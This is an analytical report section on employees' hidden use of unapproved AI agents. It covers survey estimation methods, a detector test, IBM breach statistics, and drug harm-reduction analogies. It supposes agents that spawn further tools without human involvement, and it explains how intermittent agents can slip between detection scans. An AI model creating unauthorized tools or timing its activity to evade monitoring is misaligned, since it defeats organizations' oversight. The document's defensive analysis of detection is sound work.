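In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless activities, such as working from home or missing a deadline, and reports only how many apply. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive item, such as "I ran an AI agent that my employer has not approved." Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the estimate is 30%.

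Randomized response uses chance to protect each person. Every respondent privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers "yes," anyone who rolls a 6 answers "no," and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" no longer proves anything about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how many of the answers the die forced. If p is the true share of people who ran an unapproved agent, then

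share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6)p

If 40% answer yes, p is 35%.

List experiments and the die method both need far more respondents than a direct question does. With 1,000 respondents split evenly and a typical spread in the counts, a list experiment has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It could detect hidden agents if 30% of employees ran them, but it couldn't distinguish 5% from zero. It also doesn't protect anyone to whom every item applies, so researchers choose harmless activities that few people will have done all of. The die method is more precise, with a margin of under 5 points for the same sample, but it fails if people don't trust it and answer "no" whatever they roll.

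The surveys of hidden AI use described above relied on direct questions. Indirect questions would give a better estimate of how many people run unapproved agents, but not of how many times they run them.

### What technical detection sees

Software on employees' computers can find agents without relying on anyone's honesty. Canale and Soulis consider this urgent because hidden tools could multiply, an argument they express in an equation for the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

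X next month = (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

Here A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates ρ tools a month. The organization retires a fraction δ of the existing tools each month. A fraction φ of the tools can act as agents, and each of those creates σ more tools a month without human involvement.

If σφ is less than δ, the number of tools eventually levels off. If σφ is greater than δ, it grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents. In one illustrative case, σφ is 0.10 and the organization retires 5% of tools a month, so the number grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within 14 months. Retiring 15% a month stops the exponential growth, but the organization still ends up with ten unapproved tools per employee, compared with one without agents.

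The equation clarifies the argument but doesn't prove it. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, which could be close to zero if most scripts that agents write sit unused in a folder. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out a real organization's limits on attention, computing budgets and useful tasks.

Canale and Soulis ran a small test of the detector, using 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, and repeated it five times. The agents contacted AI services, and most also ran harmless commands. Three of the ordinary workloads were copies of the agents, except that they contacted a service unrelated to AI. Simple rules based only on a program's behavior misclassified four of the nine ordinary workloads as agents, because installing software or running an automation script looks much like an agent at work. The detector also checked which service a program was contacting,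 and it made no such mistakes.

The detector found all 12 agents in most runs with a standard user account, and 11 of 12 with administrator rights. With so few agents, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74% even for agents like these. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after it failed on some of the same cases, so the result is partly a check that the corrections worked.

The agent that the detector missed when run with administrator rights worked intermittently, as many real agents do. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned that agent at 40 random moments over about seven minutes, and the detector caught it 15 times (38%). With so few scans, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

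The detector is designed to scan every hour, so an organization wouldn't necessarily miss two thirds of intermittent agents. If an agent worked through an eight-hour day and each scan independently had a 38% chance of catching it, at least one scan would do so about 98% of the time. An agent that ran for 20 minutes would probably finish between scans and escape detection. This kind of detection is therefore better at finding regular users than at counting runs, and it would miss many of the people who try an agent once. Detection is also less likely for some AI services, because the detector can recognize their connections only briefly.

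Canale and Soulis propose informing and consulting staff, then running the detector silently on a group of real employees for a few weeks and reporting only totals. Such a study could show how common hidden agents are. If organizations with different policies took part, it might also begin to show how much use continues under a ban.

### Why employees go around IT

Researchers studied these questions long before AI agents existed. According to Canale and Soulis, a 2019 review by Klotz and colleagues covered 107 studies and concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. Shadow IT usually arises because a department needs a tool sooner than central IT can provide it, and cloud services have made it easy to get one elsewhere.

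People give similar reasons for using unapproved AI. Among the users in Software AG's survey, 83% wanted to save time and 81% wanted to make their jobs easier. A third said their employer didn't offer the tools they needed, while 53% preferred to choose their own. An approved route could plausibly attract people who lack a suitable tool. It has less to offer people who want to choose for themselves, unless it includes the tool they would have picked.

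In a survey described in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the Shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provides approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully meet their needs. Among employees who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools, 57% said their direct managers knew. Managers may therefore be silently tolerating much of the use that looks hidden to the IT department, and a ban that relies on them to enforce it is likely to be weak.

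Slow procedures add to the problem. One of the Australian interviewees described working in five-year planning cycles, which are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Another expected staff to use their own subscriptions until the company could pay for an official tool. System administrators could get around the rules more easily because their accounts let them install whatever they liked.

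In 2014, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analyzed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company and found that some cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy and still do their jobs. These employees devised their own precautions, which the researchers called "shadow security." They advised companies to learn from these practices instead of trying to eliminate them. By analogy, an employee with a forbidden agent might run it only on copies of files. That would lower the incident rate of hidden use and so reduce the advantage of an approved route. But employees can only guard against dangers they know about, and many have probably never heard of prompt injection.

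According to Software AG, only 27% of office workers run security scans before using an AI tool and 29% check its data policy, although about 70% recognize the risks. Daily users are 65% more likely than occasional users to run scans.

### What happens after discovery

Once an organization discovers a hidden system, it has to decide what to do with it. Györy and colleagues (2012) distinguished approaches based on control from those that start from users' needs or let users drive the innovation. Canale and Soulis take from this work the idea that organizations should channel what employees build rather than suppress it. Fürstenau and colleagues (2021) traced the 27 shadow systems described earlier and found that organizations do both.

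These studies can't show which response leads to fewer incidents. They include only systems that someone found, and a system is more likely to be found, and to survive, if many colleagues depend on it. The 27 cases therefore probably make hidden systems look more useful than they usually are.

The Australian organizations mostly reacted mildly when they discovered hidden AI use. At one, data-loss prevention software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Others learned that employees had uploaded engineering drawings or confidential business documents, and in one case an employee had breached privacy by uploading code that contained personal information. The interviewees mostly considered the damage minor and the employees well-meaning, and several organizations responded with training and conversations. Some waited to block public AI tools until they had an approved one to offer.

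That may have been reasonable for chatbots, since the organizations had seen little harm. But an employee's record of harmless chatbot use is poor evidence of what would happen if the same employee gave an agent access to live systems.

### Hidden AI use and data breaches

The most widely cited link between hidden AI use and incidents comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analyzed the study. People who argue against bans often cite its findings that one in five organizations had a breach involving shadow AI and that breaches cost $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of it.

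IBM (2025) announced the first finding as breaches "due to shadow AI," but the interviewers asked only whether the organization had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. 20% said yes, and another 11% weren't sure. All 600 organizations had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% is not the chance that an organization with shadow AI will be breached.

By comparison, 13% of the organizations reported a breach involving AI that they had authorized. Breaches involving hidden AI were about one and a half times as common, but a difference in the amount of use could account for the whole gap. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of employees who use AI use free public tools and 42% use tools from their employer. Dividing each share of breached organizations by the matching share of users gives about 0.29 for hidden AI and 0.31 for approved AI. This calculation is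 very crude, because it combines two different samples and many employers allow public tools.

The $670,000 is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organizations with high levels of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million), whether or not the breach involved AI. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the overall average, and took 247 days to find and contain, compared with 241 for all breaches.

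Organizations with a lot of shadow AI may differ from the rest in many other ways, including country. American organizations made up 11% of the sample, and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million, compared with about $3.7 million elsewhere. If the share of American organizations were ten percentage points higher in the group with a lot of shadow AI, that alone would produce a gap of about $650,000 in average breach cost. IBM doesn't report the mix of countries in each group, but it warns that the sample was not scientific and that omitted variables could explain the results to an unknown extent.

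Another result in the report makes it harder to use as an argument for permission. IBM estimated how each of 30 factors related to breach costs. Shadow AI was associated with an extra $200,321, and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $193,511. If these were causal effects, adopting AI would add almost as much to the cost of a breach as having employees use it secretly, but probably neither figure isolates a causal effect.

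Even if IBM's estimate of the harm from shadow AI were perfect, it wouldn't show that permitting AI prevents breaches, because IBM didn't separate organizations that ban AI from those that permit it. An organization might have a lot of shadow AI because employees defy a ban or because it has no policy. AI governance policies were associated with breach costs about $147,000 lower, but these policies can be strict or permissive, and organizations that write them probably take more care over security in general.

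The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled, to 43%, and over two-thirds of the organizations had no governance process to limit it. IBM (2026) also reported that more than 20% of organizations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. Both increases could come from riskier behavior, more people using AI, or investigators looking for it more often. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* points out that the report still measures each factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation. The report's coverage also ended only a month after companies began banning OpenClaw, so it contains little information about agents of that kind.

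Incidents that happen under permitted use can easily be mistaken for evidence about shadow AI, as Samsung's 2023 leaks show. Samsung was allowing ChatGPT at the time, according to the case study by Bello and Hastings. It issued an internal warning in April, according to ITPro's *AI security tools see mounting investment*, and the ban came later. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner*, a news report on Gartner's survey, mentions the leaks while discussing the dangers of unauthorized AI, and Canale and Soulis use them to illustrate the risk of shadow AI.

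The leaks therefore aren't evidence against bans. These accounts also don't cover what Samsung's engineers did after the ban, so it remains unclear whether they stopped using ChatGPT or kept using it on their phones.

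## What public-health programs show about supervised and safer use

For illegal drugs, public-health researchers have made the kind of comparison that nobody has yet made for agents. Some of the programs they studied supervise drug use, and others replace a dangerous item with a safer one. A few governments have only removed the penalty. Results vary a lot, and much of the variation seems to come from coverage, the fraction of all risky use that takes place inside a program.

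### Supervised consumption sites

Staff at supervised consumption sites step in when someone overdoses. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be an approved way to use them in which someone monitors each run and can stop it.

Deaths inside supervised consumption sites are rare. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that Canada's federally authorized sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, with no reported deaths on site. According to openparliament.ca, an official told members of Parliament about one death at an overdose prevention site in British Columbia, a type of site that provinces can set up themselves.

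Most people survive an overdose anyway, so the 60,000 figure is not the number of lives the sites saved. In a given year, about 21% of people who inject drugs have at least one nonfatal overdose, while roughly 2% die of any cause (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024, *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*). Similarly, if an approved route for agents blocks 500 attempts to delete files, it has probably prevented far fewer than 500 incidents.

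It is harder to tell whether the sites reduce deaths in the surrounding population. Garipy and colleagues looked for studies of this question published from 2016 to 2024 and found six, all from Canada.

| Place and period | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2015–2017 | Areas that opened sites and matched areas that didn't | No significant difference in opioid deaths |
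| Ontario, 2014–2021 | Areas with more or fewer hours of supervised booths, and a weighted blend of areas without sites | No significant effect overall, but fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay |
| Ontario, 2014–2021 | Trends in areas with and without sites, with no direct test of the difference | Flat death rates with sites, rising rates without |
| Four Alberta cities, 2013–2019 | Deaths before and after sites opened | 5.9 fewer deaths a month in Edmonton, no clear change in the other three |
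| Alberta, 2017–2020 | Number of visits to sites and number of fentanyl deaths | Fewer deaths at times with more visits |
| Toronto, 2017 and 2019 | Neighborhoods before and after sites opened | 67% fewer deaths within 500 meters of a site, and a non-significant 24% fewer farther away |

The matched British Columbia study and the Ontario study of booth hours are the strongest of the six because they estimate what would have happened without the sites. Neither found a significant effect across the province. But the British Columbia study left out Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, where overdose deaths were highest, because no other area was similar enough for comparison. North America's first authorized site is there, so the study excluded one of the places where an effect was most likely.

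The more favorable results come from weaker designs. In Alberta, for example, visits to sites fell by 64% early in the COVID-19 pandemic while fentanyl deaths rose by 118%. The pandemic could have caused both changes even if the sites prevented no deaths.

The Toronto study is somewhat better than the original review suggested. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) published a correction under the same title, adding that the Toronto researchers had also mapped deaths after the sites opened. Deaths were lower closer to the sites, and the pattern grew stronger from 2018 to 2019, even after adjusting for neighborhoods' social makeup and other health services. After the correction, the study was still rated at high risk of bias.

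Low coverage is a likely reason for the weak province-wide results. In Ontario, the sites cover less than 1% of the drug use that could lead to an overdose. If that use is about as dangerous as the rest, preventing every death at the sites would reduce the province's deaths by less than 1%, a change researchers would have almost no chance of detecting. By comparison, opioid deaths across Canada fell by 23% in 2025, for reasons that included changes in the drug supply, according to iNFOnews' *Federal officials cite decline in opioid-related deaths but warn progress is fragile* (2026).

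Even in the Downtown Eastside, only 5% of injections took place under supervision in the early 2000s. Most people who die of an overdose are at home and alone, where a site's staff can't help them. Few sites allow smoking, although it is now the most common way of taking drugs in Canada.

The province-wide studies are therefore weak evidence about whether supervision works. But even if it does work, a program that reaches 1% of drug use can't do much to reduce total deaths.

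A program can supervise much more of the drug use when it operates within a single building. *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use* describes a shelter in Hamilton, Ontario, that opened a supervised room where residents could take prescribed opioids. Non-fatal overdoses fell by 82%, from 0.93 to 0.17 per 100 occupied bed nights. Some of the improvement may have come from the prescribed drugs rather than the supervision. At a Toronto site where homeless people isolated during the pandemic, nobody died while using drugs under supervision, but four people died of overdoses that no one witnessed.

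Supervised sites can also affect their neighbors. *Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime* (Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examined police records from 2014 to 2025 for the area within 400 meters of nine sites. Break-ins rose by about 50% when the sites opened, then declined by 1.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. At that pace, the increase would take almost three years to disappear. Robberies, bicycle thefts and thefts from vehicles also declined gradually.

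Results varied widely between sites. Break-ins nearly tripled around a site in Kensington Market, a neighborhood full of small shops, while assaults there fell by 28%. Most sites had no significant effect on break-ins. The overall increase disappeared when the researchers used only the two years before and after each opening, although that estimate was consistent with anything from a 33% fall to a 41% rise.

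An approved route for agents could likewise create new harms. For instance, a server that holds the credentials of everyone's agents is a more attractive target than one employee's laptop.

### What happened when sites closed

Closing a supervised site is a bit like withdrawing an approved route, so closures could test the value of supervision by removing it. Alberta closed the site in Red Deer on March 31, 2025. A study published in the journal Addiction in March 2026 followed 381 Red Deer clients and compared them with 300 clients of a Lethbridge site that stayed open. It found no significant change in emergency department visits, overdose-related ambulance calls or deaths. The study's lead institution announced that the closure had "led to no increase in overdose deaths."

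The study can't support that statement. ODPRN's *Critical Appraisal of "Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure"* (2026), by a group of Canadian drug policy researchers, points out that only 11 clients died in the 26 weeks before and after the closure, and that the study didn't report overdose deaths separately. Ambulance calls would have had to nearly double for the study to detect a change. Hospital admissions rose significantly, but the announcement didn't mention this. According to CATIE, a Canadian health information service, the study includes a caution that it lacked the statistical power to detect changes in ambulance calls or deaths.

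Red Deer also got new services that Lethbridge didn't. A mobile addiction clinic opened in the site's parking lot in December 2024, and a team began patrolling the area for overdoses the day after the site closed. Meanwhile, the share of Red Deer overdose victims who had carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, in their bodies rose from 4% to 36%. The new services could hide harm from the closure, and the rise in carfentanil could make the closure look harmful even if it wasn't.

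Both sides of this dispute have a stake in the result. An agency of the Alberta government, which favors closing sites, led the study. The study's lead author had been a paid expert witness for Ontario in a lawsuit over closures there. One critic, Ahmed Bayoumi, co-authored the Toronto study that found fewer deaths near sites, but that does not weaken the objection about only 11 deaths.

After Ontario closed several supervised consumption sites in 2025, monthly ambulance calls for opioid overdoses in Toronto rose from 192 in March 2025 to 350 in January 2026. The Canadian Drug Policy Coalition's *Organizations Worldwide Denounce Ontario's Decision to Defund Remaining Supervised Consumption Sites* treats the rise as a sign of harm. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, counters that deaths in Ontario did not go up.

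Both could be right. When a site closes, overdoses that its staff would have treated may lead to ambulance calls instead, so calls can rise even if the number of overdoses stays the same. With coverage below 1%, the closures would barely affect the province's death count even if every former client were in much greater danger.

### Needle exchange and opioid agonist treatment

Opioid agonist treatment replaces illicit opioids with a prescribed medication such as methadone, so patients inject less often or stop. The evidence that this treatment and needle exchange prevent infections is stronger than the evidence that supervised consumption sites reduce deaths.

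Tonin and colleagues examined 33 systematic reviews of harm reduction for people who inject drugs. They conclude that needle exchange probably lowers the risk of HIV or hepatitis C infection by 10–40%, and that opioid agonist treatment lowers it by 50–60%. The programs seem to work better together, plausibly because treatment reduces the number of injections and sterile syringes make the remaining ones safer.

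However, Tonin and colleagues rated most of these reviews as low or critically low in quality. Much of the underlying research is observational, so people chose whether to join a program. Those who visit an exchange may be unusually careful, which would make the exchange look more effective than it is, or they may inject more than others, which would make it look less effective.

Estimates of the effect of needle exchange also vary. One review of 12 studies estimated that it reduced HIV transmission by 34%, with a confidence interval that just included no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the reduction was 58%. A review on hepatitis C was so imprecise that people who used exchanges might have had anywhere from one-twentieth to five times the odds of infection of those who didn't.

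Walker, Akiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours*, surveyed 4,897 people who inject drugs in Kenya, in six rounds from 2012 to 2015. Over that period, the share who had used a needle program in the past year rose from zero to at least 80%. New HIV infections fell from 6.1 per 100 people per year in the first half of the study to 1.5 in the second. After adjustment for factors such as gender and housing, people who used a needle program had a 75% lower risk of infection than people who didn't.

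If 80% of people use a program that cuts their risk by 75%, total infections should fall by 60%. The actual fall was larger, perhaps because people who avoid infection can't pass it on. HIV treatment also improved during those years and made patients less infectious. The study recorded only 30 new infections, so chance could also explain part of the difference. The researchers found their first participants through HIV services, so the true coverage may have been lower.

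People who used only a needle program injected 13% more often than people who used neither a needle program nor opioid agonist treatment. Their 75% lower risk already accounts for any extra injections, but not for people who might have started injecting because syringes were available.

Coverage in Kenya also depends on whether one counts people or injections. Participants typically injected about 60 times a month, or 720 times a year. In 2017, the needle programs gave out 189 needles per user, enough for about a quarter of those injections. A company could similarly overstate its coverage if it counted everyone with an account on the approved route as covered, when some of them still did most of their runs with a hidden agent.

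Sterile syringes have a practical advantage over supervision because people can take them home and use them at any hour, even when alone. An exchange can expand by handing out more syringes, whereas a supervised site needs a free booth and staff on duty for each visit, so it has to hire more people and persuade clients to travel.

The same difference applies to agents. If a colleague has to approve each action, the approved route can handle only as many runs as reviewers have time for. An agent account without permission to delete records protects them on every run, including those nobody reviews. This suggests relying mainly on access limits for safety and reserving human supervision for the few actions that need it.

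Replacing a dangerous item removes only the danger that came from that item. A sterile syringe prevents HIV transmission through shared needles but not an overdose, and an agent that can't delete files may still leak them.

### Removing penalties in Oregon

Oregon removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs without making the drugs safer. Under Measure 110, which took effect in February 2021, people caught with a small amount of any drug faced a fine of up to $100 instead of arrest, and they could avoid the fine by completing a health assessment. The measure also paid for treatment and other services, but much of that money arrived late. Selling drugs remained illegal, so people still bought from the same unregulated market.

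Overdose deaths in Oregon rose by about 50% in 2021. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, compared Oregon with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states that resembled it before decriminalization. Spencer estimated that decriminalization caused 181 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%.

Fentanyl complicates the comparison. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, found that fentanyl's share of the drugs that police sent to laboratories jumped in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. Before adjusting for fentanyl, they estimated that Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people every six months than it would have had without the law. After adjusting, they estimated 0.51 fewer, which was not a significant difference. The confidence interval ran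 from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute about 1,186 deaths in Oregon to decriminalization from 2021 through 2023, and another 1,895 in Washington, where a court decision struck down the state's possession law. They argue that the adjustment for fentanyl may have hidden part of the law's effect.

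For example, suppose police send 1,000 drug samples to laboratories and 200 contain fentanyl. After the law changes, police make fewer arrests for possession, and the number of samples without fentanyl falls from 800 to 400. Fentanyl's share rises from 20% to 33% even though there is no more fentanyl than before. A model that adjusts for this share would count deaths that the law may have caused as effects of fentanyl.

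According to City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, Hall and colleagues still found an increase in deaths when they measured fentanyl reports per person instead, and when they applied the earlier study's method to an extra year of data. That extra year doesn't easily explain the difference between the two sets of results. Even if the law caused 117 deaths in the first two years, the top of the earlier range, reaching 1,186 would require about 1,070 more in 2023, over half of all overdose deaths in Oregon that year.

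The two sides also disagree about neighboring states. Drug Policy Alliance's *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon* (2026), from a group that supports decriminalization, describes deaths in Oregon as following a similar trend to those in California, Nevada and Idaho. Hall and colleagues found no comparable increase in those states. The alliance also notes that deaths in Oregon began to fall in March 2024, months before the state made possession a crime again that September. But deaths were falling nationally by then, so the timing is weak evidence about the law's effect.

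The new estimates make it harder to argue that Measure 110 was harmless. But fentanyl and decriminalization arrived at almost the same time, so their effects are difficult to separate with any statistical method. None of these studies found a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

A company would be doing the equivalent of Measure 110 if it announced that nobody would be punished for using agents but left those agents with full access and no logs. In the break-even formula, s would equal h, so any new use would increase incidents. People might report problems sooner if they no longer feared punishment, but that benefit would have to outweigh the harm from all the new use. To avoid Oregon's problem, a company should have the approved route working before it lifts the ban.

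### Decriminalization and prescribed opioids in British Columbia

In March 2020, British Columbia began letting doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe pharmaceutical opioids to people at high risk of overdose, a policy known as safer supply. In January 2023, it also decriminalized possession of up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs.

Researchers disagree about what decriminalization did in its first year. Dalhousie University's *Study finds drug decriminalization in British Columbia linked to significant reduction* (2025) reports that police incidents dropped immediately by 57% compared with the rest of Canada, with no significant change in hospitalizations or deaths from opioids or stimulants. The drop in police incidents is a benefit if arrests count as a harm.

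Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, compared British Columbia with a blend of other provinces over a longer period. Under safer supply alone, opioid hospitalizations were 33% higher than expected, and they were 58% higher than expected once the province added decriminalization. The estimates for deaths were too imprecise to show a rise or fall. When the researchers left out two provinces that had small safer supply programs, the further increase in hospitalizations after decriminalization was no longer statistically significant.

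Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitalizations may have risen because people became more willing to seek help after decriminalization, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean more overdoses. In *Characterizing changes to harm reduction site operations in British Columbia*, 30% of the 33 harm reduction sites surveyed reported more clients after decriminalization, which fits that explanation but could have other causes. According to Castanet, British Columbia's former chief coroner, Lisa Lapointe, objected that the hospitalization study stops at the end of 2023 and so misses a significant fall in deaths in 2024.

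Safer supply seems to have helped the people who received it. Nguyen and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Slaunwhite and colleagues, which found that recipients had a lower risk of overdose and death than similar people who didn't get the prescriptions. But only about 3% of opioid users had access to them. If the program had eliminated overdoses among that 3%, it would have lowered the total by around 3%, assuming their risk was average.

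Low coverage can explain why total harm didn't fall, but not why hospitalizations rose. Nguyen and colleagues think some recipients sold or traded their tablets, which then reached people who weren't used to opioids. Prescribers could give each patient up to 14 hydromorphone tablets a day, and 4,619 people had safer supply prescriptions in June 2023, according to *British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes*. If everyone had received the maximum, that would have been almost 65,000 tablets a day. Still, a 33% rise is a lot to attribute to tablets from so few patients. The program also began in the same month as the pandemic restrictions, and the researchers' adjustment for these may have been incomplete.

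Access meant for an approved agent can leak in a similar way. An employee who is given a login for the agent might copy it into an unapproved tool that has more features. The company would then have paid for a safer option that also made hidden use easier. It could reduce this risk by issuing logins that expire quickly and work only from the approved system.

British Columbia has since reversed much of this. In May 2024 it limited decriminalization to private homes, places where homeless people were legally sheltering, and certain health services, iNFOnews reported. The health minister later said the policy "hasn't delivered the results" the province wanted, according to WTOP's *British Columbia ending its 3-year drug decriminalization pilot project* (2026). The pilot expired on January 31, 2026, although people can still possess drugs at supervised consumption sites, according to BCCDC's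 *Decriminalization in B.C.*

British Columbia still offers safer supply, but the B.C. government (2025) announced that from December 30, 2025, all patients would have to take these drugs in front of a health professional. The rule was still in force in August 2026, and the government's *Prescribed alternatives* page listed preventing diversion to illicit markets as one of the rule's purposes. The rule should make tablets much harder to sell, but patients now have to travel to take a drug they could previously take at home, so some may return to street drugs. An organization that permits agents only when a human watches every run would face a similar tradeoff.

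### Coverage and the break-even formula

The break-even formula shows whether permission reduces incidents, but it can also show by how much. Subtract the incidents under permission from the incidents under an unenforced ban, then divide by Uh, the number under the ban. This gives the fraction of incidents that permission prevents:

reduction = m(1 − s/h) − (N/U)(s/h)

The first part is the benefit from hidden runs that move to the approved route, and the second is the harm from new runs. If there is no new use, m equals coverage, so the reduction can't be larger than coverage, however safe the approved route is.

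The drug programs show how much this limit matters. The table below ignores new use and assumes that participants would otherwise have faced average risk. For every program except Kenya's, it also generously assumes that the program eliminated the harm it targeted among the people or use it covered.

| Program | Coverage | Reduction in risk inside | Largest reduction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised sites in Ontario | Under 1% of at-risk use | 100% | Under 1% |
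| Safer supply in British Columbia | About 3% of opioid users | 100% | About 3% |
| Supervised injection in the Downtown Eastside, early 2000s | 5% of injections | 100% | 5% |
| Needle programs in Kenya | About 80% of people who inject | 75% | About 60% |

Kenya's needle programs have the least protection per participant in the table and by far the largest effect overall.

Suppose an approved route for agents is five times safer than hidden use, but only 5% of hidden runs move to it. Incidents then fall by 4%. Making the route 50 times safer would raise the reduction to only 4.9%, while moving another 5% of hidden runs to it would raise the reduction to 8%. When few runs use the approved route, an organization usually gains more by making that route useful than by adding another safeguard, especially if the safeguard drives people away.

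Low migration also lowers the break-even point for new use. In the invented company, 700 hidden runs moved, so the break-even point was 2,800 new runs. If only 50 had moved, it would have been 200. A small pilot with a few enthusiastic new users could easily exceed that, even without a serious problem.

High coverage doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. The riskiest users may stay hidden, like people who use drugs alone at home, and new use on the approved route raises coverage without reducing hidden use. In the version of the example with 4,300 new runs, 5,000 of the company's 5,300 weekly runs are on the approved route. Coverage is 94%, yet there are 30% more incidents than under the ban. A company could report the 94% as a success while 300 hidden runs continued every week, so it also needs an estimate of how many hidden runs there were before the route opened.

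## Does permission lead to more or riskier use?

The first objection to harm reduction is that permission will lead to so much extra use, or such careless use, that total harm rises. Moral hazard could cause this, because someone else bears part of the loss from an incident. It could also result from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protective measure makes them feel safer.

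Approving agents could lead employees to stop checking the agents' work, either because the company has taken responsibility for it (moral hazard) or because backups and access limits make checking feel unnecessary. Holding employees responsible for mistakes addresses moral hazard but does much less for those who believe that nothing can go wrong.

### More people, more runs and less care

Permission could raise incidents if more people use agents, each person runs them more often, or each person takes less care. In the break-even formula, N/(mU) < h/s − 1, more users and more runs per person both increase N, the number of new runs. Carelessness increases s, the incident rate on the approved route.

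Suppose 50 employees account for the invented company's 1,000 hidden runs a week, each starting 20. When the company opens an approved route, 35 of them switch to it. The table shows how large each effect would have to be, on its own, to cancel the benefit of permission.

| Effect | Term it changes | Size that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| More people | N | 140 new users with 20 runs a week each |
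| More runs per person | N | The 35 who moved go from 20 runs a week to 100 |
| Less care | s | Approved runs cause incidents five times as often as expected |

If the company has 500 employees, 140 new users would be more than a quarter of the staff. The increase in runs per person is much easier to reach, because an agent that checks an inbox every hour makes 168 runs a week. The company could therefore pass the break-even point with no new users.

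Smaller effects can also combine to cause more incidents than the ban, even if none would do so alone. If 50 new people start using agents, the 35 who moved increase their use by half, and carelessness doubles the incident rate on the approved route, the company has 0.56 incidents a week, compared with 0.50 under the ban.

Permission may also increase hidden use. Opponents of e-cigarettes argue that people who have never smoked might start with the safer product and then move on to cigarettes. Cawley and Dragone's *Harm Reduction* models when that worry is justified and when the safer product improves health. Similarly, an employee might learn to use agents on the approved route, get frustrated with its limits and install an unrestricted one. In the example, a hidden run causes as many incidents as five approved runs, so 560 new hidden runs a week would cause as many as 2,800 new approved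 ones.

### The naloxone dispute

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time, so it offers a good test of whether people take more risks when mistakes are less likely to kill them. By mid-2017, every US state had made naloxone easier to get, in many cases by letting pharmacies supply it to any resident.

States passed naloxone access laws in different years, so researchers could compare places that had a law with places that didn't yet. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found that the laws increased both theft and emergency room visits involving opioids, without measurably reducing deaths. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018), put the increases at 15% for emergency visits and 30% for theft. It also reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in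 the Midwest.

Even if these figures were right, they wouldn't prove moral hazard. People saved by naloxone may keep using drugs, which adds to later emergency visits and thefts even if nobody becomes more reckless. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from riskier behavior. According to Greene, a health care writer, critics pointed out that people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to the emergency room afterward, and that emergency visits rose over the same period as states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The two economists reran parts of their analysis and stood by their conclusions.

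EMS1, a news site for emergency medical workers, objected that the existence of a law is a poor substitute for data on how much naloxone people received. The criticism is fair, but the laws do seem to have increased distribution in some places. Doleac and Mukherjee note that one Baltimore program went from handing out 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland broadened access.

*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) used death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that opioid deaths were 9–11% lower after a state adopted a naloxone access law. The paper found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

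The two teams studied different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, so Rees and colleagues had little data on them. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* (Xuan, Walley and colleagues, 2024) mentions evidence that the link between such laws and fewer deaths came from states that acted before 2011. Doleac and Mukherjee included 2015 and used monthly figures for cities and counties, which should in principle be more precise than annual figures for whole states.

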